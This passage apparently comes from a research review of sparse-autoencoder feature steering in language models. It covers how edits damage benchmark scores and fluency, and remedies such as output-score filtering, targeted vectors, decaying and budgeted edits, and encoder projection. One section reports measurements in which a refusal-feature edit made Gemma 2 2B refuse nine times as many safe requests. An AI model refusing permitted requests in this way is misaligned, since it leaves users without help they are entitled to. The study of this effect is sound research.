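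Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured this kind of irregular response with many samples. Strengthening their disclaimer feature in Qwen3-1.7B removed the disclaimers, but suppressing it also removed almost all of them, leaving disclaimers in 3.1% of answers at −1000. Some of the text at both extremes was damaged. In Gemma 2 2B, however, moderately suppressing a similar feature made the model speak as "we" in every answer, and the text stayed as varied as before.

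Even an accurate description of a feature's average effect may be of limited use. Hoang and colleagues removed features one at a time in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in output scores. Of the 239 features they chose for the four pattern tasks, only three changed the scores in nearly the same direction each time. Among features related to cities and countries, only 25 of 10,632 did. A feature that helps to copy a word has to raise the score of a different word in each text, so there may be no single effect for a label to describe. Because effects can vary this much between texts, an edit that looks harmless on a few test prompts can still do damage on others.

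### When several features share a concept

Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in one layer of Llama and more than 150 across all 32 layers. For each of the five, they wrote a list of ten words or phrases that fit its label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for café culture. The matching feature was the most active one for only two of the five lists. An experimenter who wanted to suppress mentions of coffee would have no good way to choose among these features by label.

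Sharing damages other abilities only indirectly, by encouraging stronger edits, which cause more of the damage that the other explanations describe. Templeton and colleagues suspected that sharing was why they had to clamp features outside their observed range.

Editing all the features together avoids extreme values, but it can remove the model's ability to compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of their three features at −500 left the everyday tasks intact, while suppressing all three at −500 damaged them. They conclude that each feature can stand in for the others. Part of the difference comes from the size of the edit, because suppressing all three pushes the activation 1.91 times as far as suppressing one. Suppressing a single feature at −1000 is therefore a fairer comparison. Placeholder codes were still nine times as common with all three suppressed,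 but there were so few cases that the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

### Which explanations account for lost benchmark points

Most of these experiments did not use a benchmark such as MMLU. The best benchmark evidence comes from Seo and Kim's controls in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B. Suppressing random directions lowered MMLU scores by more than half as much as suppressing the chosen features did, so more than half of the loss came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. Comparison with random features suggests that about a third of the loss was specific to the chosen features. Seo and Kim changed the model's weights, so the proportions may differ for ordinary feature edits.

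The 29 features that Anthropic steered in Claude 3 Sonnet shared a "sweet spot", a range of steering strengths that did little harm to capability, which supports the same conclusion. Ronge and colleagues object that the features may have been harmless in that range only because they had little effect there. This is a fair criticism of the MMLU result alone, but the side effects on bias scores show that at least some of the features had a real effect.

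The direction of the edit matters too, since two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini did very different amounts of damage when clamped to the same value. O'Brien and colleagues did not report how far each edit moved the activation or how active each feature was on the questions, so it is unclear which explanation accounts for the difference. A direct effect on the output could explain why one of the features made the model drift towards answering C.

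Benchmark scores can also fall because a method edits text that needed no edit. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method on Llama 3.3 70B that pushes an activation when it falls on the wrong side of a boundary between honest and dishonest text. MMLU fell by 16 points because activations from neutral text also fell on the wrong side and were pushed too. The method largely preserved capability when steering towards compassion. It does not use SAE features, but clamping a feature at every token also edits text that needs no edit, and conditional edits probably do less damage partly because they avoid this.

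The evidence for the other explanations is less direct. Support for overlapping directions comes mostly from small models and from counts of changed features. Hoang and colleagues' ablations are strong evidence that some features are essential to several tasks, but the tasks were artificial and the model had 2 billion parameters. The mismatch between what makes a feature fire and what the feature does explains why experimenters choose features with unexpected effects, but not how far a benchmark score will fall. Fluency checks, which several studies rely on, can also miss damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that standard repetition checks did not flag some outputs whose vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal.

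One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would push a model equally far along each of a few hundred features, measure the drop in MMLU score for each, and test which property best predicts that drop: how crowded the feature's direction is, how active the feature is on the exam questions, or how strongly it affects the answer letters. Duan's predictors take little computation, so most of the computation would go into running the benchmark.

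## Edits designed to do less damage

A better-designed edit can preserve capability by doing less harm at a given strength, or by producing the wanted effect at a lower strength. Most of the remedies researchers have tried seem to work in the second way. Few of the tests include a broad benchmark, so often the only evidence that an edit preserved capability is that the text stayed fluent.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

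Arad and colleagues had found that features with a clear response to the input seldom have a clear effect on the output, so they proposed choosing features by the effect alone. Their output score requires one run of the model per feature. They apply the model's final output matrix to the feature's decoder direction, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote. Then they strengthen the feature a great deal while the model reads "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of those tokens among the model's predictions. The score is the amount by which the edit raises

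(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

A score near 1 means the model is almost certain to write that token next. In two Gemma 2 models, a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of features. The average number of expected tokens in a 20-token continuation then rose by about 0.4, from 0.5–0.6. Excluding features at random made no real difference.

Arad and colleagues also applied the filter to *AxBench*, which scores answers from 0 to 2. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

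| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues measured them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues measured them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from comparing their filtered features with the scores from Wu and colleagues. Compared with unfiltered features in the same experiment, filtering raised scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judging model may explain the rest of the reported improvement.

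The filter also reduces coverage. If a concept's feature scores low, the developer has no edit for that concept, and the filtered average leaves it out. The scores for prompting and LoRA cover every concept, including the ones that SAE features handle badly.

Jørgensen and Hansen avoided that mismatch by testing prompts on the same concepts as their features. They labelled features with the tags users give to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, dropped features with very low output scores, and chose a strength for each feature. Prompting still worked better than steering, even though they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. High output scores also don't imply few side effects, so a developer might combine the output-score filter with the kind of screening that *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tests.

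Choosing the right features matters more than using many of them. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, the success rate levelled off or fell as the number of features grew from 100 to 1,500. Replacing half of the top 100 features with lower-ranked ones sometimes raised the success rate. The paper proposes adding features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. In Llama 2 7B, this raised the strongest selection method's success rate at making text less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%, with fluency unchanged. Most of the other gains were below 3 percentage points.

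### Replacing the decoder direction

A feature's decoder direction may not be the best vector for making the model express the feature's concept. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, looked for a better vector by measuring how steering changes the text a model writes. They had Gemma 2 2B continue a short prompt with and without a steering vector, encoded both sets of continuations with an SAE, and recorded the average change in every feature. For example, one feature fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years.

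They repeated this measurement for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula to the results:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, ŷ is the predicted change in each feature, and b is the change that the formula predicts whatever the vector. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, builds a vector for feature j as

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

M_j is the column of M for feature j, so the first term is the direction that raises that feature most per unit of length. The second term is a direction that raises the features in b, which tend to change under any edit. Subtracting it reduces these shared side effects but may also weaken the edit. Suppose the two terms are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Their difference, scaled to length one, is (0.95, −0.32). It raises the target feature only 32% as much as the first term does, but it now counteracts the shared changes.

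Chalnev and colleagues set the strength of each of the 50,000 vectors so that the model's loss rose by 0.5. Matching vectors by damage is a sensible alternative to matching them by length, since vectors of the same length affect a model more in some directions than in others. But a rise of 0.5 is large. If the loss is measured in nats, perplexity increases by 65%, far more than it did when Delisle and Tan inserted any of the SAEs they tested.

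Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, extended the method from one target feature to many. They compared average feature activations on examples with and without the behaviour, and discarded features that fired on more than 1% of tokens or mainly on the beginning-of-text token. They kept the largest remaining differences and used the fitted formula to find a vector that produces those differences.

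Both teams steered towards nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger, in short continuations of "I think". GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence, and the score is the product of the two on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages from Soo and colleagues are:

| Vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of one feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Difference in means | 0.220 | 0.273 |
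| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The new method was best on eight topics in the small model but only four in the larger one, where a difference in means was best on three.

Soo and colleagues also measured capability, which most work on better steering directions omits. They gave every vector a length of one, so a given steering scale pushes the activation equally far with each method. At scales below about 50, MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores stayed near the baseline for all four methods. Scores fell sharply between 50 and 150 and approached zero at higher scales. The plain decoder direction raised perplexity more than the other methods did at scales up to 40, but beyond that perplexity rose together for all four.

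The better vectors therefore did not noticeably reduce the damage to exam scores from a push of a given length. They produced more of the behaviour for the same push, which preserves capability only if it lets the developer use a push small enough to avoid the collapse in scores. The MMLU test used 285 questions, the first five from each subject, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. It could easily have missed a real two-point loss at scales below 50. Three of the methods slightly raised MMLU-Pro scores at low scales. Soo and colleagues suggest that mild noise may have helped, but with ten questions per category, chance is a simpler explanation.

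### Choosing features that go with right answers

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, select features without labels or contrasting examples:

1. Run the model on several thousand questions and record how active each feature is as the model writes its answers.
2. In each layer, take the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with a correct answer.
3. Multiply its decoder direction by its average activation on correctly answered questions, and add the result from the last token of the prompt onward.

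In Gemma 2 2B, this raised MMLU from 52.2% to 55.5%, the gain of 3.3 points that the paper highlights. To describe unwanted changes, Cho and colleagues define a side-effect ratio:

side-effect ratio = answers that changed from right to wrong / all answers that changed between right and wrong

The edit corrected 697 answers and spoiled 182, so the ratio of spoiled answers to all those corrected or spoiled was 0.21. Fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and spoiled 1,108, a ratio of 0.41, and reached 55.8% accuracy. The ratio can distinguish between two edits with the same accuracy, but it counts side effects only on the task used to choose the features, so an edit with a low ratio on MMLU could still ruin the model's ability to write a letter.

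Much of the gain may not be knowledge at all. The unedited model could write anything in reply to a question, and some of its replies were presumably not one of the four letters. Restricting it to those letters, with no edit, raised the score about as much as the best of the methods that Cho and colleagues tuned on MMLU:

| Method, Gemma 2 2B | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.2% |
| Unedited, restricted to A, B, C or D | 55.4% |
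| One selected feature per layer | 55.5% |
| Selected features without those related to formatting | 55.1% |
| Difference in means | 55.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8% |

Cho and colleagues argue that their gain comes from more than format, because with the same random seed the edited model scored 56.3% and the restricted model scored 55.4%. But that seed was favourable, and the average over five seeds is almost identical to the restricted score. They also point out that features with labels such as medicine or chemistry retain 89% of the gain on their own. This evidence is limited because labels don't reliably describe what features do to the output. A "chemistry" feature could help just by making a bare letter more likely.

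A separate test is more informative about capability, because MMLU was not its target. Cho and colleagues chose features that increase refusals of harmful requests and varied the strength around the method's default:

| Strength, default = 1 | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
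| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At the default strength, the MMLU score barely changed, but the model refused nine times as many safe requests as it did without the edit. Half that strength produced more than half of the added refusals of harmful requests and well under half of the false refusals. At twice the default, the model broke down so badly that it hardly refused anything, yet its MMLU score fell by only 2.3 points. The drop was small because the edit starts at the last token of the prompt and an MMLU answer is a single letter, so the damage had almost no time to build up.

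GSM8K answers are long enough for that to happen. With one feature per layer, chosen for GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 54.4% to 40.3%, and the standard deviation across three runs was 24 points. Using only the best feature lowered accuracy by less than a point. Even an automatic method that optimises for a task can therefore make the model worse at that task when the answers are long.

The random control, which added one randomly chosen feature per layer, was unusually destructive and lowered MMLU to 6.3%. On the project's web page, also titled *CorrSteer* (2025), the team notes that this is far below the 25% expected from guessing and takes it as proof that the selection matters. The selection does matter, but a score that low means that most replies contained no usable letter, so the control mainly shows that the chosen features avoid breaking the answer format.

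### Editing only when and for as long as necessary

One way to limit damage is to apply an edit only when a condition is met, so that other text is unaffected. Conditional clamping for unlearning does this, and so does the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues put in front of their refusal edit. Newer methods make the condition more specific. *GAPS* (2026), which edits neurons instead of SAE features, builds on methods that steer only when the text so far shows the unwanted behaviour. Those methods change every neuron once they are active, whereas *GAPS* changes a neuron only if it helps to distinguish the unwanted behaviour from the wanted one and its current activation fits the unwanted behaviour better.

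*SteerAct* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that choose actions. It compares each SAE feature's activation history in the current run with its history in successful and failed runs and uses the comparison to decide whether to steer and how strongly. Methods of this kind make no edit when their detector misses a case that needs one.

A developer can also let the edit fade. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that constant steering often made Gemma 2 models repeat a single word, such as "Since". Xie's remedy reduces the strength with each new token t:

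α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

For mathematics problems, Xie used an exponent k of 3 or 4 and a starting strength of several hundred, which decayed to about 1 within eight or nine tokens. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength is 600 at the first token, 75 at the second and 22 at the third, so most of the edit falls on the first token. After each push, the method shrinks the activation back to its original length. If that length were 150 and the feature's direction were perpendicular to the activation, the first push would nearly overwrite the activation, leaving a vector that points almost entirely along the feature.

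This fits Xie's observation that the edit acts much like an extra guiding word at the end of the prompt. A feature related to reasoning led the base models to write out their steps, and steering with SAE features worked better than steering with a difference in means on mathematics benchmarks. Xie did not try this on the assistant version of Gemma 2 9B, whose training already includes step-by-step reasoning. Such training may be why Ma and colleagues saw no benefit from strengthening supposed reasoning features in an assistant model, although they also used constant steering.

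A decaying edit does not persist, so it suits a behaviour the model will continue once started, such as writing out a solution, but not one that needs constant steering. For instructions about format, Xie switched the decay off. The results were mixed. Steering with a difference in means produced valid JSON in 97.6% of cases, but the best SAE feature produced it in only 43.9%, less than the 67.1% from adding the word "JSON" to the prompt.

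### Finding a strength, or setting a budget

Carefully tuning one feature's strength has limited benefit. One attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude used an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, testing a range of strengths on 50 prompts and rating the answers with the *AxBench* criteria. The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at the feature's layer. With weaker edits, the model rarely mentioned the tower, and with stronger ones it soon produced strings of repeated letters.

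The useful range of strengths was narrow and depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as a large metal structure, but a request for business ideas showed no clear effect. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" was gibberish. No single strength suits both prompts, which is another reason to adjust the edit to the text.

On new prompts, the tuned edit scored 0.44 out of 2, while an instruction to mention the tower scored 1.67. Clamping instead of adding made the model mention the tower more without reducing fluency. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated words also improved the text. Steering eight features in four layers brought little further improvement.

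An edit half the activation's length gives the best compromise between topic and readability, but that is not a safe limit for capability. Fluency at that setting was about half that of the prompted model. In the same model, Yu and colleagues measured a loss of 3.4 MMLU points from editing only one token at a fifth of the activation's length.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) constructs the steering vector under a limit on how far it may move SAE feature firing rates from those of a reference collection of texts. The method describes each collection by how often each feature fires in it, and measures how easily two collections can be told apart by those rates. A feature contributes nothing to this measure if it fires equally often in both collections, and contributes the maximum if it always fires in one and never in the other. The method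 adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that should bring the firing rates closest to those of the target texts and skipping any that would exceed the limit.

Morise tested this by asking models for a question about a given topic and steering them towards one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes or alternatives. In Gemma 2 9B, when the score for fluency and format was at least 4.9 out of 5, the edit produced the intended kind more often than a prompt did for five of the seven kinds. This is one of the few results in which a feature edit beats prompting at a fixed level of fluency. It probably overstates the edit's advantage, because Morise reports the best of many strengths and two budgets. The budget mainly kept the output in the form of a question, because the reference collection consisted of questions rather than general text, and it was not designed to protect knowledge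 of law or chemistry.

### Removing a concept through the encoder

The remedies so far mostly concern strengthening. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) propose removing a feature using its encoder weights instead of its decoder direction. They worked with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space, and tried to remove gender information from pictures of faces.

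The ordinary approach, masked reconstruction, is zero ablation without the reconstruction error added back. The paper's method, Select-and-Project, trains a simple classifier to predict gender from the chosen features, then combines the features' encoder weights in the proportions the classifier learned to get a direction, v. It projects v out of each image's vector, so the combination of features that best predicted gender no longer varies between images. The table gives the remaining gender imbalance in search results, where lower is better, and the accuracy of hair colour classification in the group where it is lowest, where guessing would score 0.5.

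| Removal | Gender imbalance | Accuracy measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projection with decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projection with encoder weights | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Projection with blended encoder weights | 0.079 | 0.752 |

With the same selected features, projection through the encoder removed more of the imbalance than masked reconstruction and did less harm, though it still lost about half of the model's accuracy above guessing. Blending the encoder weights before computing v restored nearly all of that accuracy, but it reduced the imbalance by only 30%, down from 69%. Bărbălau and colleagues describe the blending as preserving performance, and it does, but largely by removing less of the imbalance.

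The comparison puts masked reconstruction at a disadvantage, because ablation with the error restored would probably have scored better on hair colour. The edit also acts on CLIP's final output, where there are no later layers that it could affect, so its effect inside a language model could be quite different.

### Which remedies faced both a baseline and a benchmark

| Remedy | Simple methods in the comparison | Evidence about capability |
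|---|---|---|
| Output score (Arad and colleagues) | Published scores for prompting and LoRA | Ratings of fluency and instruction following |
| Better directions (Soo and colleagues) | Difference in means | Perplexity and small samples of MMLU and MMLU-Pro |
| Correlated features (Cho and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, difference in means, restricted answers | MMLU during a refusal edit, without the other methods |
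| Decaying strength (Xie) | Difference in means, added words | Mathematics and instruction tests, which were also the targets |
| Budgeted vector (Morise) | Prompting | Ratings of fluency and format |
| Encoder projection (Bărbălau and colleagues) | Masked reconstruction | Classification of hair colour |

None of these comparisons includes both a well-tuned prompt and a full benchmark on unrelated tasks. Soo and colleagues come closest to a fair test of capability, and they found that their vectors and the simpler ones fail at about the same scale. In the newer comparison in *YaPO*, MMLU scores held up with every method, so the better design had no loss to prevent. However, two of the simpler methods were much more sensitive to the choice of strength, so a less sensitive method could still reduce the damage when a developer chooses the strength badly.
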